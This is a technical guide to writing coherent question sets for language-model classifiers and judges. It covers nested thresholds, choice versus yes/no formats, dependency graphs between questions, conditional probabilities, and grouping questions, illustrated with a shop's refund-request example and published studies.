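When cut-offs are nested, it is better to ask for a distribution over ranges than for a separate probability at each cut-off. Suppose a forecaster asks a model for the probability that a candidate will win an election by at least 1 percentage point, and separately for the probability that she will win by at least 5. If the model answers 0.45 and 0.48 (the numbers are again invented), the probability of a lead between 1 and 5 points would have to be −0.03.

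| Result | Probability | Probability of this result or a better one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not win | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Wins by less than 1 point | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Wins by at least 1 point but less than 5 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Wins by 5 points or more | 0.24 | 0.24 |

If *p*ₖ is the probability of the *k*th range and *t*ₖ is its lower end, then

P(lead ≥ *t*ₖ) = *p*ₖ + *p*ₖ₊₁ + … + *p*ₙ

Raising the cut-off only removes terms from this sum, so the probability of winning by at least 5 points can never exceed that of winning by at least 1.

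A decision model can answer this as a score question because the ranges are in order, but the expected level would be misleading. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which presents a family of decision models, notes that this probability-weighted average treats the levels as equally spaced. With levels numbered from 0, the expected level in the election example is 0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.24 = 1.38. The nearest level is 1, "wins by less than 1 point", which is the least probable of the four results. The forecaster should use the probabilities instead of the average.

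Scales work less well when the levels have no measurable boundaries. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations. The model matched the reference answer 87% of the time on a yes/no question about factual accuracy. On four scales for qualities such as helpfulness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. These results don't allow a fair comparison of the formats, because the questions differed and a scale has more wrong answers to choose from. If the software derives "at least 4 out of 5" from the scale, an error of one level can move a case across the cut-off.

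Models also differ in how much of a scale they use. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that one model may use all five levels of a five-point scale while another effectively uses only three. A threshold of "at least 4" may then set a different standard for each model.

### Making the intended relations hold

A seemingly obvious relation between two questions can fail because their dates or scope differ. A rate cut by June implies one by December of the same year, but "the rate will be below 4% at the end of June" does not imply "the rate will be below 4% at the end of December", because the central bank may raise it in between. Similarly, if one election question refers to the election-night count and another to the certified result, a win by at least 5 points in the first does not imply a win by at least 1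 point in the second.

The shop has to decide whether store credit counts as a refund, and which request counts when a customer demands a full refund at the start of a message but asks for only half at the end. It could ask about "money or store credit" and about "the customer's final request in this message". Every question in the set should use the same definitions.

Small choices of wording can cause confusion. Li and colleagues renamed the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" in their medical items to "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking "is the label not no?". They also wrote "Is it true that the label is not X?" because "Is the label not X?" can sound like a leading question.

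Definitions help only if the model uses them, and three of the four models that Azizi and colleagues tested relied mainly on the options' names. Deleting every definition changed one model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a set of support tickets where only the definitions contained the rule for the right answer, replacing the options' names with "A" and "B" raised accuracy by 15 points. The software for these three models included both the name and the definition in the input. The fourth model's software included only the definition, so the names did not affect its answers.

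If the shop defines "full refund" to include store credit, a model may still use the usual meaning of "refund". A name such as "full value back, in money or credit" would be safer. To test for this problem, Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice, with identical definitions but different names, and comparing the probabilities. They did not run this test on Jev, but they cite an earlier finding that renaming options changes Jev's answers too.

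Examples can also clarify a definition, though not for every model. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly models' and people's scores ranked essays, with 1 for identical rankings. For word choice in one group of essays, adding context and three scored examples raised agreement with people from 0.45 to 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.51 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

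Clearer wording can also make models agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim had a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which their five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, a standard measure of agreement among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and ordinary dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved meaningfully. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. In the shop example, someone who knows the refund policy should settle the definition.

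### Faults of wording that imitate contradictions

Some answers look contradictory because the questions are faulty. "Is the customer still asking for a refund?" and "Has the customer stopped asking for a refund?" seem to be opposites, but both presuppose that the customer once asked. If the customer never asked, "no" is the correct answer to both. A single question with the options "never asked", "asked and still wants it" and "asked but withdrew the request" removes the presupposition.

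When two questions meant as opposites use vague terms, the correct answer to both can be yes. A customer who writes "by the end of next week is fine" arguably wants a quick refund and is also willing to wait for it. The shop can replace both questions with "Does the customer ask for the money within seven days?"

Suppose a customer writes only "Can I get a refund for this?" A model may answer yes to "refund" and no to both "full" and "partial", because the customer didn't say how much. These answers break the rule that every refund is full or partial, but the fault is in the questions, which don't let the model answer "cannot tell". The shop can add the option "asks for a refund without stating the amount".

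With the option "amount not stated", the question has to ask what the message says. If it asked what the customer privately wants, someone who wanted everything back but didn't say so would fit both "full" and "amount not stated". Li and colleagues likewise defined "inconclusive" as the passages leaving the answer uncertain. If the shop does want to estimate the private wish, it needs no extra option, because the model can express its doubt by dividing the probability between "full" and "partial". For yes/no grading, *Autorubric* lets the model answer "cannot assess", and the programmer decides whether to skip the criterion or give it a set value.

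Overlapping options are easy to miss when each description seems sensible on its own. In the Jevals ticket about failed payouts, the customer also mentions an error message. The billing team's description covers payouts and the technical team's covers error messages, so the ticket fits both. Jev gave billing 0.97, but if each description were a separate yes/no question, yes could be the correct answer to both. Changing the technical description to "error messages, except those about payments" would remove the overlap.

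Options can also leave a gap. If "full" means exactly the price paid, a customer who wants the price plus the postage fits none of the shop's options. The shop can close the gap by defining the options as nothing, more than nothing but less than the price, and the price or more. Gaps are harder to notice in choice questions than in yes/no questions, because a decision model spreads all its probability over the options in the request, as *Typed Decision Models* (2026) explains.

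A conditional question can mislead if it doesn't specify whether to treat the condition as a cause of the outcome or a sign of it. The forecasting company FutureSearch asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damages. The model gave 62% if the US passed a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI systems by the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It gave the legislation only a 1.5% chance of passing. These three numbers are coherent, since a disaster might be what prompted the legislation, and they put the chance of the legislation at about 11% if there is a disaster and 0.6% if there is not. They would be absurd as a forecast of what the pause would cause, but the question didn't specify which reading was meant. Someone who wants to know the legislation's effect could ask "If Congress passed the pause for reasons unrelated to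 any AI incident, how probable would a disaster be?"

### What merging questions costs

A choice question hides errors that redundant questions would reveal. The shop's separate probabilities for "full", "partial" and "none" summed to 1.43, which showed that at least one was wrong. The probabilities from a choice question always sum to 1, even when they are wrong.

When the list of options is long, a model may also favor an option because of its position, so *Autorubric* shuffles the options by default. A programmer can also ask the question several times with the options in different orders and average each option's probability. The averages will still sum to 1. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, but if each new request moves the first option to the end, ten requests put each option in each position once.

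A model may also accept more options than it handles well. The models in *Chinese Decision* accept up to 26 options per question, but their training data had at most 16. Another set of decision models, presented in *Beveridge* (2026), allows up to 300. One version fits the questions, the options and the case into one input of 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of 300 options took ten tokens, fewer than 1,100 would remain for everything else. Splitting a long list into a broad question and a narrower follow-up avoids this, but makes the second question depend on the first.

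When labels are not exclusive, separate yes/no questions are better than one choice question. For example, a customer can ask for a refund, complain about the courier and cancel a subscription in one message. These three requests are logically independent, so the yes/no answers can't contradict each other. A choice question would divide the probability among them, and a result of 0.5 for "refund" and 0.5 for "cancellation" could mean either that the customer wants one of them or that the customer wants both. Adding an option for every combination would remove this ambiguity, but the number of options doubles with each label. Eight labels have 256 combinations, one more than the limit of 255 in *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark whose choice questions must have exactly one correct answer.

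### When to keep a redundant question

While testing a question set, a programmer should include redundant questions on a sample of real cases, because they can expose misreadings and gaps. After testing, a redundant question is worth keeping only if the software will do something different when the answers disagree, such as sending the case to a person. Its answer should never trigger an action by itself, because the software would then have two sources for the same decision, and they could contradict each other.

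For the shop, that could mean one choice question about the amount and one yes/no question, "Is the customer asking for any money back?" The software acts on the choice probabilities and uses the yes/no answer only as a check. If the choice question gives a refund request a probability of 0.68 and the yes/no question gives it 0.20, a person reads the message. Another yes/no question, about replacements, could reveal that the customer wants a replacement and that all three options are wrong, even though they are plausible. A negated question would be a poor check for a model that ignores negation, because it would flag nearly every clear message.

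The two formats rarely agree exactly, so the shop has to allow for some disagreement. It can run both questions on a few hundred ordinary messages to see how much the answers usually differ, then flag only disagreements larger than that. The extra requests are cheap. Li and colleagues paid 7.6 cents for 3,360 requests to Jev, about two thousandths of a cent each. False alarms cost far more, because a person has to read every flagged message.

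## Asking dependent questions in order

Some questions make sense, or can be answered yes, only if the answer to another question is yes. For example, asking whether a refund should cover the full amount is pointless if the customer doesn't want a refund. Survey questionnaires have long handled this with skip patterns, instructions such as "If you don't own a car, go to question 12". Software can do the same with a language model by using the answer to a parent question to decide how to handle its child questions.

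### Drawing the graph

For each question, the writer works out what must be true for it to make sense or get a yes. If another question asks about that condition, the writer draws an arrow from that question (the parent) to the one that depends on it (the child). The shop needs arrows from "refund" to "full refund" and "partial refund". It can leave "no refund" out of the graph because the software can compute it from "refund". Questions about a picture often form longer chains, such as "is there a bike?", "does the bike have a basket?" and "is the basket red?".

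The arrows must not form a loop. Suppose one colleague draws an arrow from "refund" to "full refund", and another draws one back because a customer who wants a refund must want some amount. Each question now depends on the other's answer, so the software can ask neither. To find loops, a program repeatedly removes a question that has no parents left in the graph. If it removes every question, there is no loop, and the software can ask the questions in the order they were removed. Otherwise, the remaining questions contain a loop.

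A loop usually means that an arrow is wrong. Here, the arrow from "full refund" to "refund" is wrong because some customers want a partial refund. If every arrow in a loop really marks a condition for a yes, all the questions in the loop always have the same answer, and the writer should merge them.

Language models can draft such graphs. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) have a model turn a written rubric into a graph of criteria and rules for combining them. A program rejects any graph with a loop or a missing connection and lists the faults, and the model gets a fixed number of attempts to repair them. But the program can't check whether an arrow matches the rubric's meaning. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people check 180 arrows between rubric criteria, and 91.7% were valid. The check did not cover arrows that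 the graph wrongly left out.

### Three ways to use the parent's answer

| Method | If "refund" gets no | If "refund" gets yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip the child | "Full refund" has no answer | The model scores "full refund" as usual |
| Count the child as no | The software records no for "full refund" | The model scores "full refund" as usual |
| Tell the model | The model scores "full refund" after reading that the customer wants no refund | The model scores "full refund" after reading that the customer wants a refund |

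Counting the child as no is right when the child implies the parent, as "full refund" implies "refund", but not when the child only presupposes the parent. If the shop asked "Is the customer polite about the refund?" and recorded no for everyone who didn't want one, its statistics would overstate the number of rude customers. The software should skip the question for those who didn't want a refund.

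The average score also depends on whether dependent questions are counted as no or skipped when the object they ask about is missing. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a blue bike leaning on a wall beside a dog, and the picture contains only the dog and the wall. The checklist asks whether there is a bike, whether it is blue, whether it leans on the wall, and whether there is a dog. Counting the questions about the bike's color and position as no gives one yes out of four, or 25%, while skipping them gives one out of two, or 50%.

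Both methods prevent the model from answering yes to "full refund" and no to "refund", but it can still answer yes to "refund" and no to both "full" and "partial". The shop can prevent this by asking the model to choose between "full" and "partial" in a single question whenever it answers yes to "refund".

Both methods also let the parent's answer override the child's without any evidence that the parent's answer is better. With the shop's original scores of 0.55 for "refund" and 0.62 for "full refund", a threshold of 0.6 gives no for the first and yes for the second. The software would discard the yes, even though a clear demand for all the money back is good evidence that the customer wants a refund.

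If the model is told the parent's answer, the two questions are no longer scored separately. The parent's answer may help with an unclear child question, but a wrong answer puts a false statement in the model's input. The model's answer to the child question can also still contradict the parent's answer, so the software needs one of the other two rules to guarantee consistency.

There is little direct evidence on whether telling the model the parent's answer helps. Lv and colleagues tested a similar idea, using a language model as a judge to score other models' answers against rubrics. In one version, they wrote the parent's condition into each child criterion and left the judge to decide whether it held. They trained two small models with the judge's scores as the reward. Across benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, the models averaged 70.2 when trained with the rewritten criteria and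 66.5 with the original ones. Stating the dependency therefore seems to help, even when the judge isn't told the parent's answer.

### Davidsonian Scene Graph

The method comes from automated image evaluation. To check whether a picture matches its prompt, a language model turns the prompt into yes/no questions and a vision model answers them. The share of yes answers is the picture's score. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) noticed that vision models would say a picture had no motorcycle and then say the motorcycle was blue. In another case, a model found no car but said the car was playing soccer.

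Their remedy is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of meaning. A language model splits the prompt into the smallest claims that can be true or false, turns each claim into a question, and lists each claim's parents, which are the other claims it depends on. For "a blue motorcycle", the claim that there is a motorcycle is the parent of the claim that it is blue. Three experts checked the dependencies for 30 prompts and found all of them valid.

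The published pseudocode asks all the questions, then changes a child's answer to no if any of its direct parents has a no. It goes through the questions in list order, so parents must come before their children. If "is the basket red?" came before "does the bike have a basket?", the program would keep a yes for red because the basket's answer would still be yes. It would change the basket's answer to no only afterwards, because there is no bike.

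Cho and colleagues compared three treatments of a child whose parent gets a no. These are the results with PaLI, the most accurate of their three vision models:

| Treatment of the child | Rank correlation with people's overall ratings | Share of single answers that match people's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as no | 0.571 | 73.8% |
| Drop it | 0.561 | 71.4% |
| Ignore the dependency | 0.570 | 65.2% |

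For the overall ratings, people gave each picture 1 to 5 points for how well it matched its prompt. Using the dependencies barely changed the correlation with those ratings for any of the three models. But counting the child as no raised the share of matching answers by 6 to 9 percentage points compared with ignoring the dependencies. Both results can hold because an average over many questions can rank pictures well even if many of the answers are wrong. Someone who only wants to rank image generators could ignore the dependencies, but they matter to the shop because it acts on single answers.

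The gain in matching human answers is probably smaller than it looks, because the raters had to apply the dependencies themselves. Their instructions were to mark a question as invalid when the object was missing and to answer only the valid ones, which favored the treatments that use dependencies. Cho and colleagues instead take the gain as a sign that people consider dependencies implicitly.

### Later uses

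Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation*, ranked 13 image generators with more than 94,000 questions in each of two languages. When an image failed a question, they left out the questions that depended on it. Counting those dependent questions as failures instead changed only two positions in the ranking, which fits the earlier finding about overall ratings.

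*FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to testing the vision models themselves, using questions with known answers. If a model wrongly answers whether an object is present, all the questions about that object count as wrong. A model that overlooks a bike and then correctly calls it blue gets no credit for the color. This rule stops lucky guesses from earning points, but it also makes a single mistake about an object's presence look like several mistakes about its color, size and position.

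Developers also use the graphs to train image generators. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, rewarded a generator for its share of yes answers, counting a question as no if it depended on one that had failed. A generator trained without the dependencies won 45.8% of comparisons with one trained with them. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used the same kind of checklist as one of several rewards, with 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts. Their training raised the FLUX.2-dev generator's score on a public leaderboard by 69 points, but it is not known how much of that gain came from the dependencies.

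### Multiplying probabilities

If the shop wants probabilities, it can ask for P(refund) and for P(full given refund) and multiply them. Suppose the model answers 0.60 and 0.75 for the customer's message:

P(full) = 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

P(partial) = 0.60 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.15

P(none) = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40

These probabilities sum to 1, and "full" is less probable than "refund". The same is true whatever the model answers. If *p* is its answer to the parent question and *c* its answer to the conditional one, then

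*pc* + *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) = 1

The results are therefore coherent by construction. In a longer chain, the software multiplies all the probabilities along the path. For a bike with a red basket, these are the probability of a bike, of a basket given a bike, and of the basket being red given that the bike has one.

To get yes/no answers, the shop should apply its threshold to the model's two answers, 0.60 and 0.75. If it applied a threshold of 0.5 to the products, it would again get a refund that is neither full nor partial.

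The method fails if the model answers the conditional question as if it were the plain one. In this example the correct answer to the plain question "Is the customer asking for a full refund?" is 0.45. If the model ignores the condition and gives 0.45 again, the software multiplies by the probability of a refund twice:

| | Model uses the condition | Model ignores the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
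| Full | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Partial | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A partial refund now looks more probable than a full one. The wrong probabilities still sum to 1, so checking their coherence won't reveal the mistake.

A better test is to ask two separate questions, "Given a refund request, is it for the full amount?" and "Given a refund request, is it for part of the amount?" The answers should sum to 1. A model that ignores the condition would give 0.45 and 0.15, which sum to 0.60, the probability of a refund. The shop could also replace both questions with one choice question whose only options are "full" and "partial". If the model divides its probability between them in the same 0.45 to 0.15 ratio, it will give the correct answers, 0.75 and 0.25.

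Wording the condition as an "if" sentence creates another risk. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) distinguishes the probability of B given A from the probability of the sentence "If A, then B". In elementary logic, the sentence is true whenever A is false. Read that way, "If the customer wants a refund, it is a full one" has a probability of 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, not 0.75. To measure the conditional probability, the shop could put the condition on its own line after the word "Given", as the study's prompt does.

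Multiplying makes the answers coherent, but not always more accurate. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of a claim and, separately, for the numbers needed to compute it. One kind of problem gave a news source's track record and asked for the probability of its report, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the report if the source were careful and if it were careless. The direct and computed answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

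Other models had larger gaps, and the better answer varied by model. When the direct and computed answers differed widely, the computed one was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. A programmer should therefore compare both methods on cases with known answers before choosing one.

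A small gap between the computed and direct answers doesn't prove that a model uses the condition. A model that always ignored the condition would give the report the same probability whether the source was careful or careless, so the two answers would be equal. All seven models were almost exactly right on the artificial problems that stated every probability, which is better evidence. They can evidently use a condition when given the numbers, but a customer's message doesn't contain them.

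### When the parent's answer is wrong

If the model wrongly answers no to a parent question, the software skips every question below it or counts them all as no. In the training prompts that Ban, Xie and colleagues used, the parent with the most children in each prompt had 6.3 on average, and one question had 52.

Whether the graph still reduces errors depends on how often the parent's true answer is no. Suppose a parent question has six children, and the model gets each question right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the bike is in the picture and has all six features, scoring the children separately gives 0.6 wrong child answers on average, while counting them all as no whenever the model answers no to the parent gives 1.14. If there is no bike, the averages are 0.6 and 0.06. The graph therefore adds 0.54 errors per picture when the bike is there and removes the same number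 when it isn't, so it reduces errors overall only if more than half of the pictures lack the bike.

But vision models seem especially unreliable about the features of absent objects, as in the blue motorcycle example. If the model gets half of the dependent questions wrong when there is no motorcycle, the graph helps once more than one picture in six lacks one.

One remedy is to pass on the parent's probability instead of a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, a parent score of 0.49 removes the child and a score of 0.51 leaves it untouched. If the software instead multiplies the parent's probability by the child's probability given the parent, the two scores lead to nearly the same result. An error in the parent still affects every child, but in proportion to its size. If P(refund) is 0.60 when it should be 0.90, "full" gets 0.45 instead of 0.675. Errors in the same direction accumulate along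 a chain, so four probabilities that are each 10% too low give a product that is 34% too low.

Lv and colleagues use a more general formula for a child with one parent:

adjusted child score = child score × (parent score + (1 − parent score) × *r*)

Here *r* is the share of its score that the child keeps if the parent is false. They set *r* to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where the child doesn't apply without the parent. For example, a penalty for leaving out a warning about medical uncertainty should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

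They compared three ways of turning the judge's scores into a training reward. Each figure is the average over the same three benchmarks.

| Treatment of the dependencies | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Yes/no rule | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Pass on the parent's score | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The yes/no rule did worse than ignoring the dependencies. A similar rule helped Ban, Xie and colleagues, most likely because their dependencies were stricter. A bike that isn't there can't be blue, but a medical answer with a factual error may still use other evidence well. The yes/no rule is therefore best reserved for children that can't be true without the parent.

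The adjusted scores work as rewards but not necessarily as probabilities. The judge scores each child as a plain question, so when *r* is 0 the formula has the same error as multiplying by P(refund) twice. The shop should multiply only answers to conditional questions.

Another remedy is to audit the skipped child questions. The shop could pick 100 of them at random, ask the model those questions anyway, and have a person read the messages. If the parent's no was wrong in 5 of the 100, about 5% of the skipped questions should have been asked. A yes to a skipped question warns that the parent's no may be wrong, so a person with little time can read those messages first. Zhao and colleagues likewise used the answers from before the exclusions to study how parent and child answers succeed or fail together, because the exclusions themselves would have linked them.

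### Order and delay

Which question comes first can change the outcome even when the model's scores stay the same. In the shop's original scores, "refund" has 0.55 and "no refund" has 0.51, so both pass a threshold of 0.5. If the software asks "refund" first, it goes on to "full refund", which has 0.62, and the customer gets a claim for the full amount. If it asks "no refund" first, it skips the other questions and the customer gets nothing.

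Question order can also change the probability obtained by multiplying a model's answers. The probability that a customer wants a full refund and is angry equals both P(full) × P(angry given full) and P(angry) × P(full given angry). A model might answer 0.45 and 0.60 in the first order, which gives 0.27, but 0.50 and 0.40 in the second, which gives 0.20. The shop can test both orders on messages that a person has labelled and keep the more accurate order. It can also compute a probability for every combination of answers in each order, then average the two probabilities for each combination, which keeps the resulting set coherent.

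If each call takes half a second, asking ten questions one at a time takes five seconds. The software can save time by asking all the questions without parents together, then all their remaining children, and so on. The number of rounds then depends on the depth of the graph. For the training prompts of Ban, Xie and colleagues, the depth averaged 1.7, with a maximum of 7.

Often the software doesn't have to wait for the parent's answer before asking the child question. A model that scores questions separately gives the child much the same answer whether it's asked before or after the parent, so the software can ask everything at once and then apply the graph to the answers, as in Cho and colleagues' pseudocode. The rubric system by Chen and colleagues works similarly, scoring each criterion without seeing the other scores and applying the rules afterwards. Multiplication doesn't require waiting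 either, because "given a refund request, is it for the full amount?" includes its condition whatever the parent's answer is. With a model as cheap as Jev, the unneeded answers cost almost nothing, and the shop can use them for its audit.

A question needs a separate, later call only if its prompt includes the model's own answer to an earlier question. A chat model can avoid that call by answering the whole set in one prompt. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that this almost eliminated incoherence in one model's forecasts.

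## Asking related questions together or apart

A chat model can answer the shop's four refund questions in four separate calls or in one prompt. In separate calls, each answer is still *f*(message, question). In one prompt, the model sees every question and writes its answers one after another, so each answer can also depend on the answers before it:

answer *k* = *f*(message, all questions, answers 1 to *k* − 1)

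If the model answers related questions in one response, it can write 0.55 for "refund", then subtract from 1 and write 0.45 for "no refund". But it can't go back and change the 0.55 if a later question makes that number look wrong. A programmer can also ask the questions one at a time in a single chat, so that the model sees its earlier answers but not the questions still to come.

Jev isolates questions even within one request, so it doesn't offer this choice. To get the effect of asking them together, the shop would have to merge the questions into one choice question or write earlier answers into the state.

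### How grouping affects coherence

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar tested the effect of grouping questions on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download. They showed it 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return, which could be a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise. Combining these four ranges gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "any fall" and "anything but a large rise". They measured incoherence with a score that is zero when the probabilities are consistent with one another.

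| Questions in each prompt | Incoherence compared with asking one question at a time |
| --- | --- |
| An event and its complement | Lower |
| Two loosely related events | Higher |
| All 14 events | Almost zero |

The loosely related pairs were either events that overlap without one implying the other, such as "any fall" and "a small move in either direction", or events that exclude each other. With all 14 events in one prompt, the remaining incoherence was roughly the amount that rounding would produce.

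The benefit of the full set is easy to explain, because the probabilities of the four ranges determine all the others. A model that gives them 0.15, 0.35, 0.34 and 0.16 only has to add the first two to get 0.50 for "any fall", though it is unknown whether GPT-OSS-120B worked this way. It is less clear why the loosely related pairs did harm. Extra material in the prompt may be part of the reason, since showing the model two stocks instead of one also raised the score, even for events about only one of them.

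For the shop, this suggests putting all the questions in one prompt. If the shop asked about "refund" and "no refund" in one call and "full" and "partial" in another, the model could give the first pair probabilities that sum to 1 and still give "full" a higher probability than "refund".

Repeating the separate questions and averaging the answers was a poor substitute for grouping them. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five runs, the score fell only modestly because 95% of the answers were identical in all five. Their grouping results come from one model and one kind of forecast.

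Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate chats with a single chat on more varied forecasts. They built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench questions about politics, business and technology. Ten paired a claim with its denial, ten paired two wordings of the same claim, and ten used a series of six thresholds. In one series, the questions were whether Russia would control at least 70%, 75%, and so on up to 95% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026. In the single chat, the models saw their earlier answers and answered the threshold questions in order.

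When related questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and relation. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the region, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88% chance that it would not. Asking the questions in a single chat lowered the contradiction rate for all three models and all three relations. Gemini 2.5 Pro then contradicted itself in 10% of the scenarios, and Google's Gemma 4 31B in 1 of 30.

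Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have nothing to keep their answers aligned across separate chats. However, they counted even the smallest mismatches and let the models answer with some randomness, so noise probably accounts for part of the high rate of mismatches in separate chats. In the single chat, a model could also pass the test easily by repeating its first answer when the question was reworded, or subtracting it from 1 when the question was negated. The comparison doesn't show whether the forecasts became more accurate.

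Grouping had a smaller effect on conjunctions. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used 20 character sketches, including one of a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz. Models gave probabilities that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, that both are true, and that at least one is. The probability of "both" can't exceed the probability that he drives a truck. Relative to that limit, the probability of "both" was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher in separate calls than in one call, in the four model configurations tested for this difference. Asking together moved the answers in the right direction, but the experiment did not confirm that it reduced the number of rule violations. In another test, models gave probabilities for three options that covered every case, and generating all three together did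 not produce a confirmed gain in accuracy.

### The case for asking apart

People who rate someone on several qualities tend to let one impression influence every rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920. Asking a model for several ratings together may encourage the same effect, because its earlier ratings are in its context when it writes the next one.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored summaries on four qualities in a single reply, and the earlier scores biased the later ones. When the researchers moved one quality to a later position, its scores agreed less with those of experts. Scores from a prior evaluation can have a similar influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing them to a model makes its own scores less independent.

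Whether it is harmful for one answer to influence another depends on how the questions are related. The answer to "refund" should affect the answer to "no refund". But if the model has just answered yes to "Is the customer angry?", that answer shouldn't raise the probability it gives to a full refund beyond what the message supports. No consistency check would catch this error, because the two questions are logically independent.

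Asking the questions separately doesn't fully remove the halo effect, because the model still reads the same text each time. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), models compared two answers to a prompt about an image, one criterion per call. The test included cases where people preferred one answer on some criteria and the other on the rest. On open-ended prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected these conflicts more often than any other model tested, but it still missed them completely in about a third of cases.

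The size of the effect is hard to measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 models grade essays and measured how much the scores for different traits correlated beyond what the essays' real quality would explain. This excess correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the models. But for the same human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one statistical method and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another, so these figures can't be compared across studies.

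Writing answers together can also make them more consistent with each other but less consistent with the evidence. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave six models two points on an unknown curve, told them what type of curve it was, and asked for its height at other places. When a model gave all the heights in one reply, they formed a more coherent curve but fit the two given points less closely. They also matched the stated type of curve less often, probably because errors in early values carried over to later ones. The models answered without reasoning first, so a model that reasons before answering might do better.

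The shop could have the same problem with a sarcastic message such as "Oh sure, just keep my money." A model that takes it literally might give "refund" 0.10 and then, in the same reply, "no refund" 0.90, "full" 0.08 and "partial" 0.02. These probabilities are coherent but wrong. In separate calls, the model might recognize the sarcasm when answering one question and give "full" 0.62, which would contradict the 0.10 for "refund" and reveal that there was an error.

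It might also misread the message the same way all four times. Even different models share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and found their errors so strongly correlated that the nine were worth only about two independent judges. Having the models reason before they answered made the correlation slightly stronger.

### Grading by criterion or by whole rubric

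If the halo effect did much harm, a model should grade less accurately when it scores a whole rubric at once than when it scores each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared these two modes using three inexpensive chat models. Each model graded the same 1,021 pieces of work, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies and essays by language learners. Separate grading took 5,003 calls per model, one for each judgment.

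| Model | Change in accuracy with whole rubrics | Change without the learner essays | Cost by criterion | Cost by whole rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 points | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 points | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Without the essays, none of the three changes differed significantly from zero. Averages can hide larger effects on individual questions, so anyone running such a comparison should look at each question separately. On the essays, whole-rubric grading raised Luna's accuracy on syntax from 13.2% to 30.6% but lowered it on cohesion from 44.6% to 32.6%.

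Grading each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many calls as grading the whole rubric at once, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the text a model writes, including its reasoning, and in both modes the model writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. For two of the models, the provider also charged less for the instructions repeated in every call. Separate calls also lose fewer judgments when a call fails. DeepSeek lost nine judgments to nine failed single-criterion calls, and 24 to five failed whole-rubric calls.

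Between the two modes, 24% of Luna's verdicts differed, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. But on a sample of the same work, repeating identical whole-rubric calls changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts, respectively. More than half of the difference between modes could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The two modes also ran eight days apart, so model updates may have contributed.

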